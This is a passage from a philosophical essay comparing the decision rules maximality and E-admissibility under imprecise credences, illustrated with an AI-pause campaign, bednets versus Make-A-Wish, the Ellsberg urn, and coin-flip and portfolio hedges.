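DiGiovanni gives a version in which the sweetener is evidence. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose the number rises to 40,000, and someone treats the signatures as weak evidence in favor of a pause. The extra signatures should raise q slightly on each function, shifting its range from, say, 0.45–0.65 to 0.451–0.651. If the person had thought a pause exactly as likely to lower the risk as to raise it, the new evidence would have tipped them toward thinking it lowers the risk. With these ranges, they still can't say which is more likely after taking the evidence into account.

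A person who follows maximality and a person whose precise credence is 0.5 may both choose any of the three options, but only the second must switch to supporting when it carries even the smallest bonus. Advocates therefore can't settle the matter by pointing to a minor advantage of their side and saying that everything else balances out.

### Mogensen's case for the rule

Mogensen compares maximality to supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. There is no exact height at which people start to be tall, but there are many acceptable places to draw the line. On this theory, "Anna is tall" is true if it is true wherever we acceptably draw the line, false if it is false wherever we acceptably draw it, and otherwise indeterminate. Similarly, each function in a representor is an acceptable way of making the person's credences precise. The person ranks one act above another only if every function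 gives that ranking.

Mogensen's version doesn't fully match supervaluationism. When the functions disagree, he counts the sentence "this person prefers a pause to doing nothing" as false, whereas a strict supervaluationist would call it neither true nor false. Kollin and colleagues rely more on the analogy. They argue that if the better option on any one function is the one with the higher EV, it seems to follow that one option is determinately at least as good as another only when its EV is at least as high on every function. The choice between these readings affects how we describe the undecided person, but not what the person may do.

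### Bednets, wishes and extinction

Mogensen tests how much maximality permits by comparing donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bednets, with donations to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on an average wish. One of its best-known wishes cost about $105,000 and let Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, spend a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that saving a young child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation cost a little under $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that people who want to do the most good will choose the nets, because saving a life is better than granting a wish.

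Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal, and that the indirect effects are unlikely to be. When more children survive, the population may grow. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, and the Gates Foundation's position is that preventing child deaths now reduces population size. Some studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. Their results are hard to combine because they use different methods with different weaknesses.

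Even knowing the effect on population wouldn't settle whether that effect is good. A larger population puts more strain on the environment, but it may also produce more inventions, and some philosophers think that additional lives worth living are good in themselves. Reducing malaria may also speed up economic growth, though the evidence is mixed. All these changes could slightly affect the risk of human extinction.

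The change would be minute, but the stakes are so large that it could still decide the comparison. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that measures value by total welfare and uses a conservative projection of the future population. On this estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10^−8, so one life is worth a change in extinction risk of at most

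10^−8 / 10^8 = 10^−16

or one in ten million billion. To show that the nets are better than the wishes on every function, the evidence would have to rule out that the nets raise the risk of extinction by even this much for each life they save. No study of bednets could come close to measuring such an effect.

Greaves uses bednets as an example of complex cluelessness, so we can't dismiss the effect as noise that cancels out. But the calculation depends on giving the distant future full weight. Someone who cares mainly about people alive in the next few decades won't think a change of 10^−16 in extinction risk outweighs a child's life.

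If Mogensen is right that the sign of this comparison is unresolved, maximality permits an impartial donor to give to either charity. He conjectures that comparing GiveWell's other top charities with Make-A-Wish would give a similar result, since nobody knows whether those charities raise or lower extinction risk either. E-admissibility gives the same verdict as maximality when there are only two options, but the two rules can differ when there are more.

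Mogensen doubts that even efforts aimed directly at extinction risk would be obligatory, though they target the effects that matter most. There is little good evidence that these efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and he doesn't expect any soon, because the results unfold over periods too long to observe. He suggests that the idea of deliberately improving humanity's long-run future may be no older than Enlightenment writers such as Condorcet and Godwin. Without such evidence, people rely on intuitive guesses, and such guesses have a poor record where researchers can check them.

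He doubts whether maximality would *require* such work. Weak evidence doesn't show that the work is bad, and it usually means that neither the work nor its alternatives dominate the other. He also calls for further study before drawing a firm conclusion. The evidence on some nearer goals is better than he allows for. For example, we could observe whether a treaty reduced the number of laboratories handling a dangerous pathogen. Someone who gives the treaty's other effects little weight could then judge whether it was good or bad overall, but an impartial altruist still wouldn't know whether it improves the next million years.

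### How much the argument claims

Mogensen doesn't insist that maximality is correct. He finds that every rival he considers also has drawbacks, so we can't rule maximality out and should avoid conclusions that conflict with it. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them, gives full weight to the long term, and accounts for how uncertain we are.

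This result is weaker than a proof that the donor may choose Make-A-Wish. If we can't exclude a rule that permits the choice, we can't be certain that the choice is wrong, but a stricter rule might still be correct. Similarly, someone persuaded by Mogensen should no longer say that impartial concern for the future clearly requires campaigning for a pause, but they would need a further argument to say that it clearly permits not campaigning.

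### Whether the rule permits too much

Critics have objected to maximality on several grounds. Some did so in essays responding to DiGiovanni's argument about unawareness, written for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 2026) on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible.

One complaint is that maximality permits almost anything. Consider someone deciding, purely for their own sake, whether to have children. There are good arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, so it's plausible that having children has the higher EV on some functions and the lower EV on others. Maximality then permits either choice, which doesn't seem a bad result, since most people think either can be reasonable. The case of a government trying to choose the best policy is more troubling. Social science research is so often inconclusive that few policies will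 have a higher EV than their rivals on every function, and it would be disappointing if maximality permitted a well-meaning planner to pick almost any of them.

DiGiovanni accepts that maximality permits a very wide range of actions for someone who cares impartially about all consequences. He finds this counterintuitive but suggests that the problem may be the enormous scope of the goal. The same rule is much more demanding for an ordinary goal. Maximality forbids someone who wants to avoid serious injury from wandering blindly in the road, because no plausible function makes that safer than using the pavement. On this view, maximality should permit a planner fewer actions as the aim becomes more local, such as reducing unemployment over the next two years.

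Some critics think that strange possibilities undermine even the local cases. For example, we might live in a computer simulation whose designers reward people for walking in the road. To affect the verdict, a function in the representor would have to give this possibility so much more weight than the opposite one, that the designers punish such people, that the difference outweighs everything we know about traffic. It's hard to see why a reasonable representor would contain such a function.

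Other critics are sure that funding bednets is better than funding a charity that would deliberately spread malaria, and they reject any view of credences that leaves this open. A real charity of that kind would also have terrible effects on trust and on the people who ran it, so its effects wouldn't be the exact opposite of the bednets'. But a critic can stipulate a charity whose effects are exactly opposite, and maximality would then permit supporting it if we can't tell whether the nets do more good than harm overall. This is a serious problem for maximality. DiGiovanni replies that a counterintuitive decision rule doesn't justify ad hoc changes to our beliefs. This seems right, because disliking the verdict is no evidence about the effects of nets on population. But we could still keep the imprecise credences and change the rule.

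A permission under maximality is also fairly weak. It covers only total expected consequences, so honesty or compassion can still rule the act out. Even for consequences, the formula implies only that the person has no strict preference. Concluding that there is *no reason at all* to favour one option requires the further premise that only unanimous agreement can supply such a reason. Most of the remaining objections are aimed at this premise.

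### Lost information, outliers and jumps

A person whose range for q is 0.45 to 0.65 leans towards thinking that a pause would help. Maximality permits this person the same actions as someone who leans the other way, with a range of 0.35 to 0.55, because both ranges include values above and below 0.5. Critics object that the rule ignores most of the information in a range, even though a main argument for using ranges is that they express more than a single number can.

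The information does affect which changes would alter the verdict. With the original range, a side benefit of just over 0.1 would make supporting the pause dominate doing nothing, while opposing it would need a side benefit of just over 0.3. For the person who leans the other way, these thresholds are reversed. But the thresholds are little help to someone who has to decide today with no side benefit on offer.

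Maximality does not let someone defend an option just by finding a scenario in which its rivals fail, because each function in the representor assigns probabilities to all the scenarios, good and bad. Critics also liken the use of maximality to motivated reasoning because they think one can defend any option this way. They are right that people apply the rule in this lazy way, and the previous section's test of the switching value is a useful guard against it.

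The objection about outliers is harder to answer. Philosophers sometimes picture a representor as a committee whose members each hold one probability function. Under maximality, any member can block a preference. If q ranges from 0.4999 to 0.99, the EV of supporting the pause ranges from −0.0002 to 0.98. Supporting is better than doing nothing across almost the entire range, and much better across most of it. Where doing nothing is better, the difference is at most 0.0002. Maximality still permits both doing nothing and opposing the pause.

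In the critics' most vivid case, people face a lifetime of torture. An action would spare all of them on the most favourable probability function and add a moment to their suffering on the least favourable one. Maximality permits standing by. A defender can say that compassion forbids standing by even though the rule permits it, but the defender then concedes that the rule misses something, because the case for helping seems to come from the expected consequences.

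Outliers also produce sudden jumps. If new evidence raises the bottom of the range from 0.4999 to 0.5001, maximality goes from permitting all three options to requiring support for the pause. Much stronger evidence that raised only the top of the range, from 0.65 to 0.99, would not have changed the verdict. A longer time horizon can cause a similar jump in the other direction. Suppose an intervention is sure to do 1 unit of good this year, and its later effects could add or subtract up to 0.1 for every year we count. After t years, its total value lies between 1 − 0.1t and 1 + 0.1t. Maximality therefore requires us to prefer the intervention to doing nothing if we look nine years ahead, but not if we look eleven years ahead.

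Ordinary maximisation of expected value has jumps too. A person with a precise credence of 0.499 must oppose the pause, and a person at 0.501 must support it. But the two options are almost equally good there, so choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.004 in expected value by the person's own credence. When the range runs from 0.4999 to 0.99, maximality permits opposing the pause even though this has an expected value of −0.98 on the most unfavourable function. The jump itself is therefore less of a problem than the fact that it can happen when the options differ greatly in expected value on much of the representor.

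### The reply from incompleteness

Defenders of maximality answer all three objections by appealing to where the representor comes from. In their view, a person has a set of functions because they can't complete their judgements about what is plausible. If they thought one function less plausible than another, they would already have dropped it. Each remaining function is an admissible way of completing those judgements, and the set contains no further information about how the functions compare.

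If that is right, the members have no weights, and we can't count how many favour each option. The claim that "almost the entire range favours supporting" assumes that we can measure how much of the representor lies above 0.5. But proportions, like midpoints, change when we express a range in odds. A fifth of the range from 0.4 to 0.9 lies below 0.5, but when the range is expressed in odds, only about a twenty-fifth lies below even odds. The person's evidence doesn't determine which proportion is correct. For the same reason, being at the end of an interval doesn't make a function an outlier that should have less influence. Only the functions' agreement or disagreement stays the same however we describe them, and maximality uses this information.

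Critics answer that people can evidently tell plausible functions from implausible ones, and that it would be strange if they could only sort them into "in" and "out". Vague endpoints seem to help the critics' case, since someone who hesitates over whether to admit 0.42 but has no doubt about 0.55 appears to regard 0.55 as better supported. If plausibility comes in degrees, the representor is the result of imposing a cut-off on a graded scale, and a rule that responds to those degrees would lose less information. Defenders can answer that the hesitation shows only that it is unsettled whether 0.42 belongs in the representor, not that it belongs to a lesser degree.

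I don't think either account of the representor fits every case. For a real decision, it helps to look at the source of the credence functions that rank the two options differently from the rest.

In the pause example, values of q below 0.5 rest on definite arguments, such as the worry that only careful developers would comply. People who find those arguments weighty shouldn't be overruled just because they are outnumbered, and the reply from incompleteness is convincing there. It is much less convincing when permission to do nothing depends on functions that nobody has argued for. This happens when the only functions against an action lie in a thin strip at the edge of the range, which the person included because they couldn't say exactly where to stop.

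## Comparing an option with the whole menu: E-admissibility

Maximality lets the person in the pause example do nothing. E-admissibility is a stricter rule that can forbid this. It permits an option only if that option has the highest EV on the whole menu, alone or tied, on at least one function in the representor R:

permitted options = {a in the menu : on some Pr in R, EV(a) ≥ EV(b) for every b in the menu}

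Isaac Levi proposed the rule in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), and Mogensen calls it the liberal rule. If we picture the representor as a committee, the rule permits every option that is at least one member's favourite. Maximality requires only that, for each rival, some member rates the option at least as highly, and it can be a different member for each rival. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, notes that the two definitions differ in little more than the order of "some function" and "every rival".

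### Levi's reason for the rule

In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) says a function belongs in a person's representor if the person hasn't ruled out using it to calculate expected values. Levi thinks these functions are neither true nor false, and that none is more probable than another. They differ in this way from hypotheses about a coin's unknown bias, which are true or false and which a person can think more or less probable.

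If an option is best on at least one of the probability functions a person is willing to use, expected value gives them no ground for rejecting it. If it isn't best on any of them, none of them supports choosing it. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, says that nobody should treat such an option as fit to choose, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible. Levi had once tolerated maximality in special cases, but gave that up after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

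Levi doesn't claim that all the options that pass are equally good, and the person may use some further test to choose among them.

### From two options to three

With two options, the rules agree. If b doesn't dominate a, then a has at least as high an EV as b on some function. Since b is the only alternative, a maximizes EV on that function.

A third option breaks this link. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give a simple case in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003). One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of the event could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. The certain payment is better than the first bet when the probability is below 0.4 and better than the second when it is above 0.6, so neither bet dominates it and maximality permits it. But at every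 probability one of the bets has an EV of at least 0.5, so the certain payment is nowhere-optimal and E-admissibility forbids it.

Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits. An option that is best on some function has no rival that beats it on that function, so nothing dominates it.

On a finite menu, E-admissibility and maximality also require a particular action in the same cases. If E-admissibility permits only one option, that option is uniquely best on every function, so it dominates all the others and maximality requires it too. Switching from maximality to E-admissibility may therefore rule out doing nothing, but if maximality permitted several options, E-admissibility will still permit at least two.

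### The pause with a small cost or benefit

In the pause example, a small change is enough to make the rules disagree. Suppose that campaigning for either side has a side effect whose value is the same on every function. The side effect might be a loss of 0.02, because campaigning takes time, or a gain of 0.02, because campaigners learn something useful.

| Side effect of campaigning | EV(support) | EV(oppose) | Where doing nothing is best | Does E-admissibility permit doing nothing? |
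|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2q − 1 | 1 − 2q | Only at q = 0.5, in a three-way tie | Yes |
| Sure cost of 0.02 | 2q − 1.02 | 0.98 − 2q | Uniquely best between 0.49 and 0.51 | Yes |
| Sure benefit of 0.02 | 2q − 0.98 | 1.02 − 2q | Nowhere | No |

Maximality permits all three options in every row. In the last row, supporting the pause has an EV of −0.08 when q is 0.45, and opposing it has an EV of −0.28 when q is 0.65, so neither campaign dominates doing nothing. But the EVs of the two campaigns add up to 0.04 on every function, so at least one of them is always 0.02 or more.

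The side effects don't have to be equal, because only their sum matters. If supporting the pause also trains researchers, which is worth 0.05, and opposing it has a side effect worth −0.02, the two EVs add up to 0.03. Then on every function at least one campaign is better than doing nothing, so E-admissibility forbids doing nothing. If the sum is negative, doing nothing is best over some interval of q, and the rule permits it when the person's range overlaps that interval.

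So whether a person may stay at home can depend on whether an evening of campaigning is slightly pleasant or slightly tedious, even though the outcomes at stake are worth +1 and −1. This is odd, but less so given how little one campaigner affects the chance of a pause. Suppose this influence is so small that the main payoffs are +0.001 and −0.001, while the side effect is still 0.02. Then, on every function, doing nothing is better than both campaigns if the side effect is a sure loss, and worse than both if it is a sure gain. The two rules agree either way. They differ only when the side effects are small compared with the person's influence on the outcome, as they seem to someone who gives the whole future full weight.

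But that person will struggle to find a side effect with a sure value. Suppose the side effect of campaigning is beneficial on some functions and harmful on others, and q is 0.5 on one of the functions where it is harmful. Doing nothing is best on that function, so E-admissibility permits it. To conclude that the rule forbids inaction, an impartial altruist has to know whether the side effects are good or bad overall in the very long run, and the unawareness argument gives reasons to doubt that anyone knows this.

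### Ties and outliers

Without side effects, doing nothing is permitted only because of a tie at a single value of q, and it's debatable whether a tie should be enough. Bradley describes two £1 bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays only if the next ten tosses all do. The second bet never has the higher EV, but it ties with the first if the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails, so E-admissibility permits it.

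Kalpak (2022), in *Decision rules for imprecise Lockeans*, and Bradley both fix this by also rejecting any option if a single rival does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Kollin and colleagues use the same condition in their version of maximality. With the usual range of 0.45 to 0.65 for q, the fix changes nothing, because each campaign does worse than doing nothing on some functions.

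E-admissibility doesn't remove maximality's problem with outliers. When q ranges from 0.4999 to 0.99, the rule still permits opposing the pause, which is best only at the very bottom of the range. Rejecting maximality because a narrow range of credence functions can block a preference is therefore a weak reason to adopt E-admissibility, under which the same functions can make an option permissible.

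### What pairwise comparisons miss

Levi objects that maximality ignores relevant information about how much better or worse the options are. He compares two problems in which the probability of an event could be anything from 0 to 1. In the first, one gamble pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, another has these payoffs reversed, and refusing both pays nothing. The second problem is the same except that the gambles pay $45 and lose $55. These are the sure-benefit and sure-cost versions of the pause on a different scale. E-admissibility forbids refusing in the $55 problem and permits it in the $45 problem. Maximality permits it in both, because no option dominates another in either.

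In the earlier paper, Levi adds an argument about a spectator who can bet on either player in a tennis match and knows nothing about their abilities. The bets are slightly favourable, as in the $55 problem. If she learned each player's objective chance of winning, she would take one of the bets, whatever the chances were. It therefore seems strange for her to refuse both just because she doesn't know them.

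This argument is persuasive where there is an objective chance whose value the person could learn. It is less clear that it carries over to the pause, where nobody can say what the objective chance of a lower risk would be. We could replace the chance with the credence the person ought to have, and argue that someone who would campaign on any value of q should campaign now. But this suggests that one of the functions is the right one, and Levi denies that the functions are true or false. A defender of maximality can accept that every precise version of the person would campaign and still deny that the imprecise person must do so.

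Pairwise comparisons are also insensitive to gaps in a representor. Suppose someone's representor contains only q = 0.45 and q = 0.65, taken from two models of AI development. Even when 0.02 is subtracted for campaigning, opposing is worth 0.08 on the first function and supporting is worth 0.28 on the second, so doing nothing is now nowhere-optimal. E-admissibility forbids doing nothing, but would permit it if the representor also included every value in between. Maximality gives the same verdict with or without the gap, because an option that is ahead of a rival at both ends of the range is ahead everywhere between them.

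Levi avoids such gaps by requiring the representor to contain every weighted average of its members. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010), in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, drop this requirement, partly because averaging can destroy a judgement that two events are independent. Suppose two events are independent on each of two probability functions, and each event has probability 0.2 on the first function and 0.8 on the second. The probability that both happen is then 0.04 on the first and 0.64 on the second. On the function halfway between them, each event has probability 0.5 and the probability of both is 0.34 rather than the 0.25 that independence requires, so averaging has introduced a correlation that was absent from both original functions.

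Schervish and colleagues go further and construct two representors that differ by a single probability function on their edge. An option is E-admissible on one representor but not on the other, yet the same options are maximal on both, even if the menu also includes every lottery over the options. So the difference between the rules doesn't depend only on which lotteries are available. But this example gives little reason to prefer E-admissibility for a decision about AI, where people can't say whether their probability range stops at 0.42 or at 0.45.

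### The Ellsberg urn

Mogensen's first reason for preferring maximality comes from a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People choose between two bets that each pay $100, one on red and one on black. They then choose between two bets on a second draw that also pay $100, one on "red or yellow" and one on "black or yellow". Many people choose red and then "black or yellow", the bets with known odds.

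Let b be the credence in black, which could be anything from 0 to two thirds.

| Bet | EV | Ahead of its rival when |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | b is below one third |
| Black | $100b | b is above one third |
| Red or yellow | $100(1 − b) | b is below one third |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | b is above one third |

No single value of b puts both popular bets ahead. Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility is inconsistent with this pattern of preferences, while maximality allows it. If preferring known odds is reasonable, that counts in favour of maximality.

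The test seems less decisive than this. Each choice has only two options, so the two rules agree, and both permit the popular bet each time. Maximality doesn't provide a strict preference for red over black either, since red would need the higher expected value on every probability function. Levi explains the popular choices with a further test, which compares each bet's lowest expected value across the urn's 61 possible compositions. Red has a minimum of $33.33 and black has a minimum of $0. In the second choice, "black or yellow" has a minimum of $66.67 and "red or yellow" has one of $33.33. A person can therefore choose the popular bets for their security without ranking them higher in expected value. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* likewise argues that sets of probabilities can make the Ellsberg choices permissible, but that something else has to explain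 why a person prefers one particular bet each time.

The rules do disagree if the person chooses both bets together as a package. The popular package is worth $100 on every function. Two of its rivals are red with "red or yellow", worth $133.33 − $100b, and black with "black or yellow", worth $66.67 + $100b. If each of these rivals also carries a $1 bonus, their values sum to $202 on every function, so on each function at least one of them is worth $101 or more. E-admissibility therefore forbids the popular package, but maximality permits it. People who think it reasonable to give up a dollar for known odds have a reason to favour maximality, and should be equally willing to let the undecided person do nothing in the sure-benefit version of the pause.

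### When the menu changes the verdict

Mogensen's other objection is that E-admissibility violates what he calls binary independence. This condition requires a rule to be based on preferences between pairs of options, and the preference between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Maximality satisfies it because whether one option dominates another does not depend on any third option.

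The sure-benefit version of the pause shows the violation. E-admissibility permits both options when the choice is between supporting the pause and doing nothing, and when it is between opposing the pause and doing nothing. When all three options are available, it forbids doing nothing, although neither campaign is better than doing nothing on every function. Bradley compares this to ordering in a restaurant, where someone willing to choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when the menu has all three. Bradley finds this intuitively compelling and counts the violation against E-admissibility.

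The restaurant comparison works well if the diner ranks dishes on a single scale. The pause is different because the reason not to support it is that it might backfire. That risk is a reason to do nothing when the person can't oppose the pause, and a stronger reason to oppose it when they can. The new option therefore changes what the person's reasons support, and it isn't obvious that a good rule should ignore this. Levi also points out that choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit anyone to judging it best on all the functions. So a person who does nothing in each of the two smaller menus hasn't committed to a ranking that the larger menu could contradict.

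Seidenfeld and colleagues find support for Levi's side in Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, who called an option of this kind "superfluous". Even so, the dependence on the menu is a practical drawback. Before using E-admissibility to tell someone that they can't stay neutral, we have to check that campaigning against the pause is a real option for them. The rule may allow an employee of a pro-pause charity who can't work for the other side to do nothing, even though it forbids this to a freelance writer who could work for either side.

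### A better-targeted alternative

Most real choices involve far more than three options, and Mogensen considers how this affects his comparison between bednets and Make-A-Wish. If these two charities are the only options, both rules permit the donor to give to Make-A-Wish. The probability functions that favour Make-A-Wish are those on which the nets do harm, for example by increasing the population when a larger population is bad. But on the functions where the harm comes from population growth, a family planning programme that slows this growth would presumably be better still. If the nets do harm in some other way on other functions, a programme aimed at that harm might beat Make-A-Wish there.

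Some illustrative values show how this would work:

| Function | Bednets | Make-A-Wish | Family planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth is good | 10 | 1 | −5 |
| Population growth is bad, and family planning works | −5 | 1 | 10 |
| Population growth is bad, and family planning backfires | −5 | 1 | −2 |

If the representor contains only the first two functions and their weighted averages, Make-A-Wish is nowhere-optimal. Even halfway between the two functions, it is worth less than the nets and family planning, which are each worth 2.5. E-admissibility therefore forbids giving to Make-A-Wish, while maximality permits it because neither rival is better on both functions. If the representor also contains the third function, E-admissibility permits giving to Make-A-Wish because it is best on that function.

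Mogensen doubts that donors can exclude functions like the third. Many programmes that seemed sensible turned out to have no effect or to make things worse. To rely on family planning here, a donor would need robust evidence that a particular programme reduces population growth and has no harmful side effects. Mogensen leaves open whether any programme meets that standard.

The doubt is reasonable, but a probability function on which family planning backfires isn't enough by itself to make donating to Make-A-Wish E-admissible. Every other charity on the menu must also be no better than Make-A-Wish on that same function, and this condition gets harder to meet as the menu grows. Granting wishes would have to be the best use of the money in the world on at least one reasonable view of the evidence, which is much more demanding than not being clearly worse than bednets.

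Campaigning for a pause is also permissible only if it is the best option on at least one credence function in the set. Suppose that on the functions where a pause helps, working on ways to verify that developers comply would help more, and that on the functions where a pause does harm, opposing it is better. Joining the general campaign for a pause is then never the best option, so E-admissibility forbids it. Adding options to the menu can therefore rule out campaigning as well as doing nothing.

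## When a mixture or a portfolio rules out doing nothing

Maximality and E-admissibility disagree about options that are never best but that no single rival dominates. That disagreement depends partly on what counts as an option. If a person can toss a coin to choose between two actions, or divide a budget between two projects, that mixture or portfolio is also an option, and it may dominate doing nothing.

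### Thornley's coin flip

In August 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley used coin flips to argue against DiGiovanni's unawareness argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that his essay won first prize in a competition for critiques of that argument, but didn't significantly change the minds of the judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni.

Thornley imagines someone who has no idea whether a proposition X is true. Their credence in X is below 0.01 on at least one function in the representor and above 0.99 on another. They have three options:

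- 100-If-True saves 100 lives if X is true, and none otherwise.
- 100-If-False saves 100 lives if X is false, and none otherwise.
- 1-For-Sure saves one life either way.

If p is the credence in X, the first bet saves 100p lives in expectation, the second saves 100(1 − p), and 1-For-Sure saves one. 1-For-Sure is better than the first bet when p is below 0.01 and better than the second when p is above 0.99. Neither bet is better than 1-For-Sure at every p, so maximality permits it. But at every p one of the bets saves at least 50 lives in expectation, so 1-For-Sure is never optimal and E-admissibility forbids it.

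DiGiovanni's first premise makes justified impartial preferences depend on what people can expect their idealised selves to favour. Thornley adds three principles, and quotes DiGiovanni's own writing to show that he would probably accept them:

- **Dissent:** if B has a higher EV than A on some function in the representor, the person can't expect their idealised self to rate A above B.
- **Unanimity:** if A dominates B, the person can expect this.
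- **Justification:** if the person can expect it, they are justified in preferring A to B.

The first of Thornley's two challenges is to DiGiovanni's premise. Even if the three options differ only in their consequences, so that no promises or rights are at stake, choosing 1-For-Sure seems wrong. Thornley infers that the person must be justified in preferring one of the bets to it. Since Dissent and the premise together rule this out, he rejects the premise. But someone could share the intuition and keep the premise, because E-admissibility forbids 1-For-Sure by comparing it with the whole menu, without ranking either bet above it.

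The second challenge grants the premise and adds a fair coin. The person commits to 100-If-True on heads and 100-If-False on tails. On every function, this mixed action has an EV of

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 − p) = 50

The coin flip dominates 1-For-Sure, so by Unanimity and Justification the person is justified in preferring it. That contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion that no such preference is ever justified. It's less clear which step of his argument fails. His third premise is that our picture of the consequences is too coarse to compare any two actions. If "actions" includes coin flips, the example contradicts that premise, though the conclusion still follows from the premises.

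When the coin flip is an option, maximality also forbids 1-For-Sure. It doesn't require the person to flip the coin, because each bet is still the best option under some of the probability functions.

The same holds for less extreme credences. Suppose p runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and an option saves 30 lives for sure. Neither bet beats that option on every credence function, because each bet's expected value falls to 20 lives on its least favourable one. The coin flip between them does, since its expected value is 50 lives on every function.

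### Why a dominating mixture exists

Thornley's example is an instance of a general result from game theory that for every nowhere-optimal option, there is a mixed action that dominates it. A rational player won't use a strategy that isn't a best response to any belief about what the opponents will do. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a finite game these are exactly the strategies that some mixed strategy beats whatever the opponents do. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extended this from finite sets of strategies to compact ones, which can be infinite but must include their own limits.

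To apply the result to credences, we replace the opponents' moves with states of the world. Pearce's players may hold any belief, whereas a representor contains only some probability functions, so we need a slightly different theorem. Schervish and colleagues prove one for representors that are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they contain every weighted average of their members). For such representors, if the menu is finite or compact, every nowhere-optimal option is dominated by a mixture of E-admissible options.

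With three options and one uncertain proposition, the proof uses only straight lines. This version follows *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (Long 2024). Suppose N is nowhere-optimal and neither A nor B dominates it.

1. For each credence p in the range, plot how far A's EV is above N's. Do the same for B. Both plots are straight lines.
2. Since A doesn't dominate N, its line is at or below zero at one end of the range. The same is true of B. It can't be the same end, or N would be best there. So one line rises from left to right, say A's, and B's falls.
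3. At every p, at least one line is above zero. A's line must therefore rise above zero before B's line sinks to it, and the two lines meet at some height c above zero.
4. Choose the lottery between A and B that makes the two slopes cancel. Its line is flat and passes through the meeting point, so the lottery beats N by c on every function.

In Thornley's example the slopes are 100 and −100. A fair coin cancels them, and c is 49.

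The lottery needn't be an even one. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, has a case where the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. If p is the probability of heads, the first two have EVs of 4 − 4p and 2 + p. Neither dominates the third. The first line falls four times as fast as the second rises, so we give the first option a 20% chance and the second an 80% chance:

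0.2 × (4 − 4p) + 0.8 × (2 + p) = 2.4

That is slightly more than 2.35 on every function.

The result can fail if the representor has a gap. Suppose it contains only p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and the sure option in Thornley's example saves 60 lives. On each function, one of the bets is worth 90, so the sure option is nowhere-optimal. But for any lottery between the bets, the EVs on the two functions sum to 100, so on at least one of them the lottery is worth at most 50, which is less than the sure option. If we fill the gap, the representor includes p = 0.5, where the sure option is best, so the result no longer requires a mixture that beats it. The requirement that the representor be closed matters only at its edge, as in the case Schervish and colleagues built from two representors that differ by one function.

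Troffaes also proves the converse, that no mixture can dominate an E-admissible option. On the function where that option is best, no rival has a higher EV, so no average of rivals does either. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit the same options when every lottery is available. Anyone who prefers maximality because it is more lenient needs a reason to exclude the lotteries. In the pause case with a sure benefit of 0.02, for instance, a coin flip between the two campaigns has an EV of 0.02 on every function, so maximality also forbids doing nothing if the coin flip is available.

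### A hedge between two projects

Dividing a budget between options can have the same effect on EV as choosing between them at random. It is also more familiar, and few people would want to settle a decision about human extinction by tossing a coin. St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, proposed that donors apply maximality to whole portfolios, because a portfolio can be better than doing nothing on every view the donor finds plausible even if no single part of it is.

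Suppose a donor can fund either of two projects, and everything depends on a proposition H. Project A is worth +10 if H is true and −4 if it is false. Project B is the reverse. The credence in H, written h, runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The EVs are

EV(A) = 10h − 4(1 − h) = 14h − 4

EV(B) = 10(1 − h) − 4h = 10 − 14h

| h | Project A | Project B | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
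| 0.8 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 3 |

Each project's expected value ranges from −1.2 to 7.2, so both are sign-ambiguous. If the donor can fund only one project or none, maximality permits doing nothing. But if the donor can split the money equally between the projects, the portfolio has an expected value of 3 on every function, assuming that half the money does half the good and half the harm. The portfolio therefore dominates doing nothing, which maximality then forbids.

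Any portfolio that gives A between one seventh and six sevenths of the money has a positive EV for every h in the range. Maximality also permits funding A alone or B alone, since A alone is best when h is 0.8 and B alone is best when h is 0.2. St Jules would choose among the portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every view, which would exclude funding A alone, but presents this as a preference, not a requirement of rationality.

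A portfolio is also safer than a coin flip in a way that EV doesn't measure. A donor who flips a coin between A and B gets either +10 or −4, while a donor who funds half of each gets +3 whether H is true or false.

The hedge works because a project gains more if it succeeds than it loses if it fails. With payoffs of +10 and −10, an equal split between the two projects would be worth nothing. Likewise, with the payoffs of +1 and −1 used earlier, equal donations to the campaigns for and against an AI pause would cancel out.

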